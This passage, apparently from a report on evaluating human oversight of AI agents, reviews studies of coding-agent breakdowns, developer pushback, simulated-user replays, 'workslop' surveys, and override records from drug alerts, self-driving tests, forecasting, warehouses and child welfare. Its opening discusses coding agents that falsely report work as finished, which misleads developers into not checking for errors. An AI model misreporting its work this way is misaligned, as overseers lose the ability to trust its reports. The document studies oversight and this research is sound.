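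Inaccurate self-reports deserve particular attention from operators because a false claim that the work is finished can stop the developer from looking for errors, and so affect the other measures. Operators can also check for false claims fairly easily by comparing what the agent reports with its test results.

The method cannot detect silent rejection, where a developer fixes the code without leaving an objection in the log. Tang and colleagues think this happens more with small coding errors than with violated constraints, which people tend to complain about. If so, violated constraints make up less than 38% of all the problems developers have, and the case against relying on compliance alone is stronger than it appears from the table.

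The same rule makes another of their results less informative. Of the breakdowns that the log shows were resolved, the agent fixed 91.49% after pushback. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but a high figure was almost guaranteed because the study included breakdowns only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected. It would mostly miss problems that agents noticed and fixed before anyone complained.

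Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. A session had a 51.9% chance of at least one breakdown if the previous session had any, compared with 33.6% if it had none. This could reflect a strained working relationship, but some projects may be harder than others.

This study and SWE-chat are not independent evidence, because 5,785 of this study's sessions (28%) came from SWE-chat's early data. The rest came from developers who had published their chat histories using another tool, SpecStory. Both sources overrepresent early adopters who are willing to work in public.

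### Repair and ordinary iteration

People often discover what they want by looking at a draft. Someone who sees a designer's poster and asks for a larger title has not necessarily received bad work. *Repair* means correcting work that fell short of what the person asked for, or of what a competent worker would have understood from the request. *Iteration* means developing work that was reasonable when delivered. Only repair is evidence against the agent, but both produce corrections, rewritten lines and extra messages.

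SWE-chat's labels only partly separate them. The labelling model's instructions class a request to change a button's colour as ordinary progress, but "actually, let's do X instead" as pushback, even if the agent had done exactly what the user first asked. Pushback was especially common in work on user interfaces, at 74% of prompts, perhaps because people find it hard to describe a good layout before seeing one.

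Tang and colleagues found about five breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. The pushback rate in SWE-chat's April release was about eight times as high. One breakdown can lead to several complaints, and Tang and colleagues' stricter method must have missed some real problems, but much of what SWE-chat counts as pushback may still be people changing their minds or refining a request.

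*Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui et al., 2026) introduces an AI model of that name and reports revisions from a different kind of work, the model's development. It analyses 769 tasks recorded by 56 project participants. For 627 tasks, the records show what happened to the AI's main output. People or AI substantively revised 354 of these outputs (56.5%), but participants rejected only 1.0% outright. In 75.4% of the revised tasks, the AI made the changes after a person gave feedback, and in 19.2% a person edited the output directly.

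The researchers interpret these revisions as the normal development of a draft. This is plausible because the participants threw away so little, but the records don't show whether a revision fixed a mistake or followed a change of plan. The participants were building an AI model, and much of the data is their own account of how useful AI had been to them. They were probably more skilled with agents, and more favourable towards them, than most operators' staff. A project can have a revision rate as high as 56.5% while its members seem content with the AI's work, but this figure is not a benchmark for other workplaces.

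An operator could separate repair from iteration by asking what the agent could have known when it did the work. Suppose a clerk asks an agent for a list of unpaid invoices, sorted by supplier, with totals before tax:

| The clerk's next message | What the agent could have known | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for totals before tax" | The clerk had said so | Repair |
| "Leave out the ones we cancelled" | A sensible employee would have guessed | Probably repair |
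| "Sort it by due date instead" | The clerk had asked for something else | Iteration |
| "Add the invoice that just came in" | The invoice did not exist yet | Iteration |

People will disagree about cases like the one in the second row. When two researchers in Tang and colleagues' study labelled the causes of 100 breakdowns, such as unclear instructions from the developer, they agreed only 65% of the time. An operator should therefore have two people label a sample and report how often they agree. If they often disagree, a small change in the repair rate means little.

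### Replaying a session with another agent

Even with good labels, comparing agents is difficult because users give them different tasks. *SWE-WhatIf* gives several agents the same task and a simulated version of the same user. A language model infers from a recorded session what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what prompted each request. The simulated user then responds to a new agent based on these inferences. For example, if the real user complained that the first agent had committed code too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

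The score combines success with the burden on the user. It multiplies the percentage of the user's goals that the agent meets by (real messages + 1)/(simulated messages + 1), counting only the user's messages after the opening request. Suppose the real user sent five messages and two new agents each meet 80% of the goals. An agent that needs three messages scores 80 × 6/4, or 120, and one that needs nine scores 80 × 6/10, or 48. A message that answers an agent's useful question lowers the score as much as one that repeats an instruction the agent ignored.

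To test the simulator, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with one agent told to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another told to repeat them. The agent that avoided them had a win rate of 66.3% with the new simulator, counting ties as half a win. Its win rate with the three rival simulators was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which was not distinguishable from chance. The new simulator is clearly better, but it is not precise enough to judge a single session, because the agent that repeated the unwanted actions scored higher in 23 of the 89.

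Sixteen people also replayed sessions of their own with three agents. After reading the results, 14 changed their ranking of the agents, and 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their task. They said 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them and another 38% partly did.

The method misses some of the same things the recordings miss. It treats whatever users did not object to as accepted, so if a developer fixed the agent's code without comment, the corresponding simulated user is happy with that code. The simulated user also reads every action the agent takes, which few real users do.

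### Rework outside coding

Outside software development, most workplaces have nothing like a commit history, so evidence on rework comes mainly from surveys. These generally don't separate agents' output from other AI-generated work. The best-known survey, by Stanford University researchers and BetterUp Labs, a coaching company's research arm, asked 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves someone else to correct or complete it. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% had come across some in the past month, and that each instance took them just under two hours to deal with.

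The Decoder reports that the survey estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the monthly cost applies to the roughly 40% of employees who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to over $22 million a year. Both figures depend on people's memory of how long they spent on it.

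The survey is more useful for showing who does the rework. Suppose a salesperson asks an agent for a market report, glances at it and sends it to a colleague, who spends two hours correcting the figures. The agent's log shows a satisfied user and no rework. The colleague may not even know that an agent was involved. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. The report may then damage the salesperson's relationship with the colleague rather than with the agent, since 42% of people in the workslop survey said they had less trust in colleagues who sent them workslop.

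Software companies have published larger estimates. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at large US companies. They spent an average of about four and a half hours a week revising or redoing AI output, but 92% said AI made them more productive. Both can be true if AI saves more time than the corrections take. It is unclear how much of that time went to fixing mistakes, because people revise their own drafts too.

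Other figures are hard to use. HR Dive reports a survey by Zety, a CV-writing service, in which two-thirds of workers spent "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting workslop, which could mean any number of hours. HR Dive also cites a finding by the software company Workday that rework and low-quality output cancel out nearly 40% of the productivity gains from AI, which would leave more than 60% of the gains.

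In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users say they spend less time searching for information and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. However, these users have probably found that AI suits their work, and the colleagues who receive their output may have a different experience.

Rework counts also leave out the time people spend checking work that turns out to be correct. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes the engineering professor Karen Feigh on this "verification burden". She points out that people usually know when they have finished making something, but have no such signal when they are looking for errors that may not exist. If a clerk spends two minutes checking each of 40 invoices and finds nothing wrong, the firm will record no rework, despite the 80 minutes of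 checking.

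## Override records from medicine, driving and business planning

Hospitals, car companies and planning departments logged people's overrides of automated systems long before AI agents existed. Most of these systems give a single warning, score or number, which a person accepts or overrides. The records are evidence about people and earlier systems, so an operator can reuse their methods more safely than their figures. The most useful methods are those for determining whether the person or the system was right when the person rejected the system's proposal.

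### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor prescribes electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, such as a warning that two drugs interact. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) still cites rates above 90%.

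Researchers review patients' charts to judge whether doctors were right to override an alert. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), a researcher sampled 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, collected the chart data from the day of each alert, and applied written criteria for an appropriate override. A senior physician then reviewed every case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The researcher and the senior physician agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They knew that some of the doctors might be frequent overriders, but not which ones.

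Across the 23 studies in the review, the results varied widely even for alerts of the same type:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

A high override rate may therefore reflect bad alerts, careless doctors or both. One of the reviewed studies, on dose alerts, shows how to separate the two causes. Doctors overrode 93.0% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Out of every 1,000 alerts, doctors overrode about 826 appropriately and 104 inappropriately. A doctor who made no mistakes would still have overridden at least those 826, so the high rate was mostly due to bad alerts.

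But the same figures also reflect poorly on the doctors, who accepted only 70 alerts. Even if all 70 were valid, the doctors followed only 40% of the valid alerts (70 of 174). An operator could not have learned either fact from the 93% alone.

Some alerts fail because of how hospitals have set them up. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert reminding doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appears if a doctor opens the process before the pharmacist has finished their part, when the doctor can't yet usefully act on it. Other alerts concern a decision the doctor has already made. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), a study of painkiller alerts based on patients' genes, doctors became more likely to override with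 each additional alert. The alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, and a doctor has good reason to continue a drug that the patient already takes without trouble.

Some overrides are still unsafe after practices remove weak alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. Forty-five of the other 158 put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and 26 put them at risk of heart damage. The sample included only frequent overriders, so it cannot show how often other prescribers' overrides were appropriate.

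### When an override is not a disagreement

Software may log an override even when the doctor follows the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in a year. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If those overrides count as agreement, doctors rejected about 37% of the alerts.

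Other overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

The reason a doctor picks from a list when overriding an alert is weak evidence. A hurried doctor may click whichever option closes the window, and choosing "will monitor" does not show that anyone monitored the patient. A hospital could check by looking for a follow-up blood test in the patient's record.

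Frequent false alerts can also turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors dismiss valid alerts too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) still calls this "alert fatigue" the central challenge for such software. It cites a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than ten, although the data were partly self-reported. The proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity, requiring a justification for overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts according to how each prescriber usually responds. All three have looked feasible in single-site studies. But suppression could create the kind of feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, since software that learns from a tired doctor's overrides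 may hide valid warnings.

### California's disengagement reports

For over a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report when people took over from the software. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published these "disengagement reports" every year.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. They also had to report each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

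Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives a simple score. Waymo reported 63 disengagements for 2017, or one every 5,596 miles, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used that year's reports to argue that the technology was not safe enough to operate without a human driver. But the DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

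Companies' reports were hard to compare, partly because each company had to decide when safety had "required" a takeover. The DMV's own *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the rule is much narrower.

Companies also gave their drivers different instructions and tested on different roads. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each car would make 20 dangerous errors if nobody stopped it. Company A tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They prevent all 20 errors and take over 80 times unnecessarily, for a total of 100 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They prevent 15 errors and take over five times unnecessarily, for a total of 20 disengagements, or one per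 5,000 miles. Company B's figure looks five times better, although its drivers let five dangerous errors happen. If company A decides not to count its 80 unnecessary takeovers, it too can report one per 5,000 miles.

The reports also excluded simulations, driving on private roads, tests in other states, and commercial services running under deployment permits. A company could therefore find and fix its worst problems in Arizona before testing its cars in California.

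California's disengagement reports released in February 2026 covered more than nine million test miles. On 28 April, the state's DMV adopted rules that abolish this reporting, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules took effect the same day, according to *USA*, a regulatory notice from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The main replacement reports became compulsory 120 days later, around 26 August.

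The DMV accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, and concluded that disengagements had not provided "meaningful safety insights". The companies had an interest in making this argument, but company A's 80 needless takeovers partly support it.

When a test driver is in the car, companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. For driverless tests, they must report each time a car gets stuck, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report hard braking, which the DMV's adopted text defines as slowing by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35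 miles per hour or more.

The braking rule is the clearest improvement because a sensor can apply it without anyone judging the driver's motives. Reports of system failures still depend on the company's explanation of why the driver took over. If every component is working but the car is about to misjudge a cyclist, people could disagree about whether its software has "failed".

These rules may not last. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports that the California Teamsters union had vowed legal action and that leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn the rules. In late 2026 the DMV also barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

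### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

No disengagement report could establish what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone. Sales forecasting largely avoids this problem. Software predicts next month's sales of a product, a planner may change the figure, and a month later the company knows the actual sales. It can then score both figures against the same outcome:

Value of the override = |system's figure − outcome| − |planner's figure − outcome|

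Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, the planner changes this to 130, and the company sells 120. The software's error is 20 and the planner's is 10, so the override reduces the error by 10 even though the planner overshot. If the company had sold 105, the errors would have been 5 and 25, and the same override would have increased the error by 20. One result may be luck, so the method needs many cases.

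Overrides are easiest to evaluate in sales forecasting because the forecast usually has little effect on how much customers want to buy. It can still affect recorded sales. If the software forecasts 100 units and the company stocks only that many, it cannot sell more than 100 even if customers want 120, so the forecast will look perfect.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) applied this kind of scoring to more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

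*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) is an earlier article on the same companies. Outside the fourth company, a retailer, adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. If the planners had made only their downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

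Fildes and Goodwin also interviewed forecasters and sat in on their meetings. They suggest that a large change takes nerve, because senior managers will notice a mistake, so planners make one only when they have good information. Small changes often seemed meant mainly to show that the planner was doing their job. Optimism, perhaps encouraged by colleagues in sales, probably explains the bad upward adjustments.

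Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of their forecasts. The useful changes differed from the useless ones in size and direction, which the override rate alone would not have shown. An operator could similarly sort overrides of an agent's figures, such as cost estimates or delivery dates, by the size and direction of the change.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The planners were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not the most likely sales, so they might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 on purpose. The score counted this caution as error, which made the adjustments look very harmful. The retailer still had a problem, because it called both the sales prediction and the stock estimate "forecasts" and other managers could easily confuse them.

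A clerk who overrides an agent may be pursuing a goal that nobody gave the agent, and this is hard to discover unless the clerk records the reason. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of more recent research at a large retailer, also finds that whether an override helps depends on the circumstances. Managers improved on the software's forecasts when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain. They could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had poorly designed incentives.

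Pricing overrides are harder to score because a price affects sales. If the software's price is €10 and a manager changes it to €12, the company never learns what it would have sold at €10. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues addressed this with a field experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the prices people had proposed, so they could compare products where the override took effect with similar ones where it did not. To limit the business risk, they blocked only overrides that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly, so the experiment tests people's least promising overrides rather than typical ones.

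### Warehouse workers and their instructions

At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, warehouse workers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

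They distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information the algorithm lacks, such as that an item will not bend to fit the box, and has a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker is unwilling or unable to carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because fitting everything in would take ten careful moves. Both look the same in a log, but the first calls for better data and the second for simpler instructions.

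Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised field experiment, workers switched to larger boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for these packages also fell by 4.5%, which is better evidence of improvement than the fall in switching, because workers have less reason to switch when the algorithm prescribes a larger box from the start.

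Amazon, by contrast, reportedly aims for fewer manual interventions in its warehouse staffing software and plans stricter enforcement. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report that managers have repeatedly overridden or dodged the software, which recommends where to move workers. The managers say it misses conditions on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers distrusted recommendations that might leave their own area short of staff.

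Both explanations for the overrides could be true. A manager may know that a slowdown will pass, and may also want spare staff even if that hurts the rest of the warehouse. Enforcement would reduce the overrides in either case, including any that were saving Amazon money. To tell the two explanations apart, Amazon could compare output across the whole warehouse on similar shifts with and without the override.

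### Child-welfare scores that were wrong by accident

A software fault once showed child-protection staff false risk scores, which researchers could not ethically have done to test whether staff would notice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

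The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown incorrect scores, though most were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown with recalculated ones to see whether workers went against the tool more often when it was wrong.

Workers overrode the tool more often when it was wrong. They decided against investigating 34% of all flagged cases, but 43% of those that the tool should not have flagged. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise.

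The outcomes of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They did so only in the highest range, and even there they investigated most of the cases flagged in error. Some of those investigations may still have been justified, because the recalculated score is what the model should have displayed and doesn't measure the child's actual danger.

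The workers may not have noticed any fault in the software. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, so they could reach a sound decision without asking whether the score was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both this access and the workers' experience of making such decisions before the tool existed mattered, and ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. The same doubt applies to a clerk who sees only an agent's summary of an invoice, or who has never matched invoices by hand.

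The outcome data are also incomplete, because nobody investigated the families whose cases the workers dropped. Bail records have a similar gap. If a judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, the court can see whether the defendant commits an offence or misses a hearing. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what would have happened. Scoring only the releases could make an overly strict judge look good.

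Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to estimate the accuracy of overrides despite this gap. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

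Forbidding overrides would have improved most of these judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges. An operator with a few supervisors could look for similar differences among them, but would need many scored overrides from each to tell skill from luck.

### What makes an override informative

An override is most informative when the operator has a recorded reason, a known outcome and a comparison with what the system would have done. Suppose a clerk changes the agent's tax code on 50 invoices and gives one of two reasons. The firm's accountant later establishes the right code for each invoice without knowing who chose which:

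| Clerk's reason | Overrides | Clerk right | Agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supplier's tax status has changed" | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| "Looks wrong" | 30 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 12 | 8 |

The overrides produced 18 more correct codes than leaving the agent alone would have. All of the benefit came from the clerk's knowledge of suppliers, which the firm could give to the agent. When the clerk acted on a hunch, the results were slightly worse than the agent's. The firm needs to record outcomes to know who was right in the 50 disagreements. But if it didn't also record the clerk's reasons, it would see only that the clerk was usually right to intervene, and not why.

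The comparison is easy here because the agent's original code stays in the log. It is harder when the clerk stops an agent halfway through a long task, because each later step would have depended on the one the clerk prevented. The firm could save a copy of the agent's state and let the copy finish in a test environment where it cannot send a payment or an email. If a task is low-stakes and reversible, the firm could instead ignore a random sample of overrides, much as Huelden and colleagues blocked some prices, provided the clerk knows about this.

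Some decisions, such as whether to drop a supplier, have no clear outcome. For these, the firm could adapt the hospitals' chart review by asking two people to judge each override independently, using only what the clerk could have known at the time. They should also judge some of the agent's proposals that the clerk accepted.

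## Service-quality surveys, ratings and expressed frustration

Override records can help an operator judge whether a clerk was right to reject an agent's work, but a clerk can be right every time and still hate working with the agent. The obvious way to find out is to ask the clerk. Marketing researchers have asked customers of banks and repair firms similar questions since the 1980s, and they have long disagreed about what to ask and how to score the answers.

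### Performance and expectations

Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988) built *SERVQUAL*, the best-known questionnaire of this kind. (This Parasuraman is a marketing researcher, not the co-author of *Humans and Automation*.) They started with 97 statements about ten aspects of service, tested them on 200 shoppers, and dropped those that fitted poorly with the rest. A second round with 800 customers of a bank, a credit-card company, a repair firm and a telephone company left 22 statements in five groups. The definitions below are theirs, and the examples are invented.

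| Dimension | Definition | Possible statement about an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tangibles | Physical facilities, equipment and appearance of staff | Its reports are easy to read |
| Reliability | Performing the promised service dependably and accurately | It matches invoices correctly the first time |
| Responsiveness | Willingness to help, and prompt service | It acts on corrections straight away |
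| Assurance | Staff's knowledge and courtesy, and their ability to inspire trust | It knows the tax rules that apply to us |
| Empathy | Caring, individual attention | It takes account of how our firm works |

Customers rate each statement twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first for what firms of this type should offer (the expectation, E) and then for what the firm in question does offer (the perception, P). The score for each statement is P − E, which can range from −6 to +6. Each dimension's score is the average of its statements' scores, and the overall score is the average across the five dimensions.

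Suppose two operators both give an agent an average rating of 5.5, but one expected 6.5 and the other 4.5. Their gaps are −1 and +1. A survey of performance alone would make them look equally content, although the first is disappointed and the second pleasantly surprised. The first operator may have expected more because their work is more demanding or because a salesperson promised too much.

The gap is harder to use for tracking an agent over time. If the second operator's rating rises to 6 the following year, but their expectation rises to 6.5 because they have seen better agents, their gap falls from +1 to −0.5 even though they think the agent has improved. Operators with very different experiences can also have the same gap. An operator who expected 1 and got 2 has a gap of +1, as does one who expected 6 and got 7.

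Parasuraman and colleagues checked their scores against customers' overall ratings of each firm. Customers who called a firm excellent had higher scores than those who called it good, who had higher scores than those who called it fair or poor. Reliability was the strongest predictor of the overall ratings at all four firms, and empathy was the weakest. If the same is true of agents, dependable work will matter more to operators than a caring manner. But empathy scores overlapped with reliability and assurance scores, so the analysis may have understated empathy's importance.

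### The case for measuring performance alone

Cronin and Taylor (1992), in *Measuring Service Quality*, argued that SERVQUAL conflates satisfaction with attitude, and questioned whether asking about expectations helps explain how customers judge quality. They tested SERVPERF, a version half as long with only the performance questions, and concluded that it might be the better measure.

Critics also object to subtracting one rating from another. Each rating contains random error, and subtraction removes much of what the two ratings have in common while keeping the errors from both. Suppose the two sets of ratings vary equally and each has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation between people is real. If the two correlate at 0.5, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

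Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry replied in *Alternative Scales for Measuring Service Quality* (1994) that the evidence had not established that SERVQUAL suffered from these problems or that asking people directly about the gap worked better. They also split expectations into *desired service*, a blend of what customers think a firm can and should provide, and *adequate service*, the least they will accept. The range between the two is the "zone of tolerance". If a clerk wants an 8 out of 9 from an agent, would accept a 5 and perceives a 6, the agent is acceptable but has room to improve.

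Their field test suggests that asking about gaps directly can confuse people. Some customers rated a retailer's service against their desired and minimum levels, side by side. For several statements, the average answers implied that the service compared better with the desired level than with the minimum, which is impossible. Customers who rated the desired, minimum and actual levels separately gave consistent answers.

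Later evidence partly supports both camps. *The validity of the SERVQUAL and SERVPERF scales* (Carrillat, Jaramillo and Mulki, 2007) combined 17 studies and found that the two questionnaires predicted customers' overall judgments of quality equally well. It recommends SERVQUAL for diagnosing problems and SERVPERF when a survey has to be short. Elliott likewise found that SERVQUAL may give managers more help in deciding what to change. An operator could therefore ask about performance every month and about expectations once or twice a year. Carrillat and colleagues also found that SERVQUAL was more predictive when adapted to its setting, so the statements are worth rewriting to suit agents.

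The two questionnaires were compared on how well they predicted the customer's overall judgment, which is also an opinion. A clerk who never notices wrong tax codes will rate the agent highly for reliability on either questionnaire.

### Single-question scores

Many companies ask customers only how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company to a friend or colleague. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 ("promoters") minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6 ("detractors"). Fred Reichheld introduced the score in 2003 as the one number a company needs to grow, saying this question was more closely related to financial performance than the others he had tested. According to Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0*, two-thirds of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, now use the score.

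The question is quick to answer, but the score discards much of the information in the answers. The score is zero if five clerks give an agent 10 and five give it 0, and it is also zero if all ten give it 7, although only the first team has a serious problem. If the five unhappy clerks raise their answers from 0 to 6, the score does not change.

Small samples also make the score noisy. If 40 of 100 respondents are promoters and 30 are detractors, the score is +10, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. An operator with a few dozen staff could see large swings from month to month even when opinions haven't changed.

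Asking whether someone would recommend the agent suits a customer who can shop elsewhere better than a clerk whose employer chose it. The clerk might find the agent maddening at work and still recommend it to a friend with simpler invoices. Reichheld's original claim was also about company growth, not the quality of a working relationship. A single question can still flag a problem if the operator then asks for the reason.

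### Trust questionnaires

Trust concerns what people think an agent will do next, including when nobody is watching, whereas satisfaction mostly concerns work it has already done. Trust questionnaires typically ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I can depend on the system" or "I am wary of the system".

Survey answers can help explain a low intervention rate. A clerk who rarely intervenes but reports low trust may be short of time or believe that objecting is pointless. High trust may be misplaced, so it is harder to interpret without planting errors to see whether the clerk catches them.

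The MATRIX tool, from a 2025 questionnaire study, asks about the machine's conduct, so a low score points to something a developer could change. Another 2025 questionnaire study, by Scharowski and colleagues, found that trust and distrust form separate factors, so combining them into one score can lose information. Suppose one clerk scores 6 out of 7 on trust and 5 on distrust, because the agent is excellent at matching but dangerous with tax codes. Another clerk has no strong views and scores 4 and 3. If the operator reverses the distrust scores and averages them with the trust scores, both clerks get 4.5, which hides the first clerk's concern about tax codes.

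Asking about each task separately would preserve more of that warning. Ventura and colleagues found that stated trust can be badly calibrated, so the operator could then compare the answers with the agent's accuracy on each task. A questionnaire developed for AI that gives advice may also need retesting with agents, since "I can depend on it" could refer to an agent's answers, its actions or whether it stops when asked.

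Other scales measure the relationship itself. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one that studied coding breakdowns) had 32 people plan trips or write stories with two versions of an AI system: a standard assistant that people directed, and one that managed the work and called on the person for preferences, judgment or permission. On a scale that originated in research on doctors and patients, the 16 people who planned trips rated the version that managed the work higher on listening (6.3 against 5.1) and lower on coldness (2.2 against 3.7).

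People's travel plans were also more accurate with this version, so the better ratings may partly reflect better work. But the version's guidelines called for casual language, encouragement, humour and emoji, any of which could make software seem less cold. The study reported only its significant results, so the overall pattern may look more consistent than it was. An operator that uses such a scale without also measuring the quality of the work may end up choosing the agent with the most pleasant manner.

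### A randomised experiment at Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few large studies to measure people's reactions to a supervised agent with a proper comparison group. It reports an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, involving 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats.

The workers were remote and gig-based, and typically handled about three chats at once. Alibaba randomly assigned 345 of them to a control group, which answered every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised a language-model agent that handled "AI-eligible" chats about standard problems, and answered all other chats themselves. AI-eligible chats made up only 5.8% of the total.

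The data cover the two weeks before the agent's introduction and the 17 days after it. The researchers compared the change among supervised-agent workers with the change in the control group over the same period, which removes stable differences between workers and the effects of unusually busy days. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Ratings were from 1 to 5.

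| Effect of introducing the agent | All chats | AI-eligible | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
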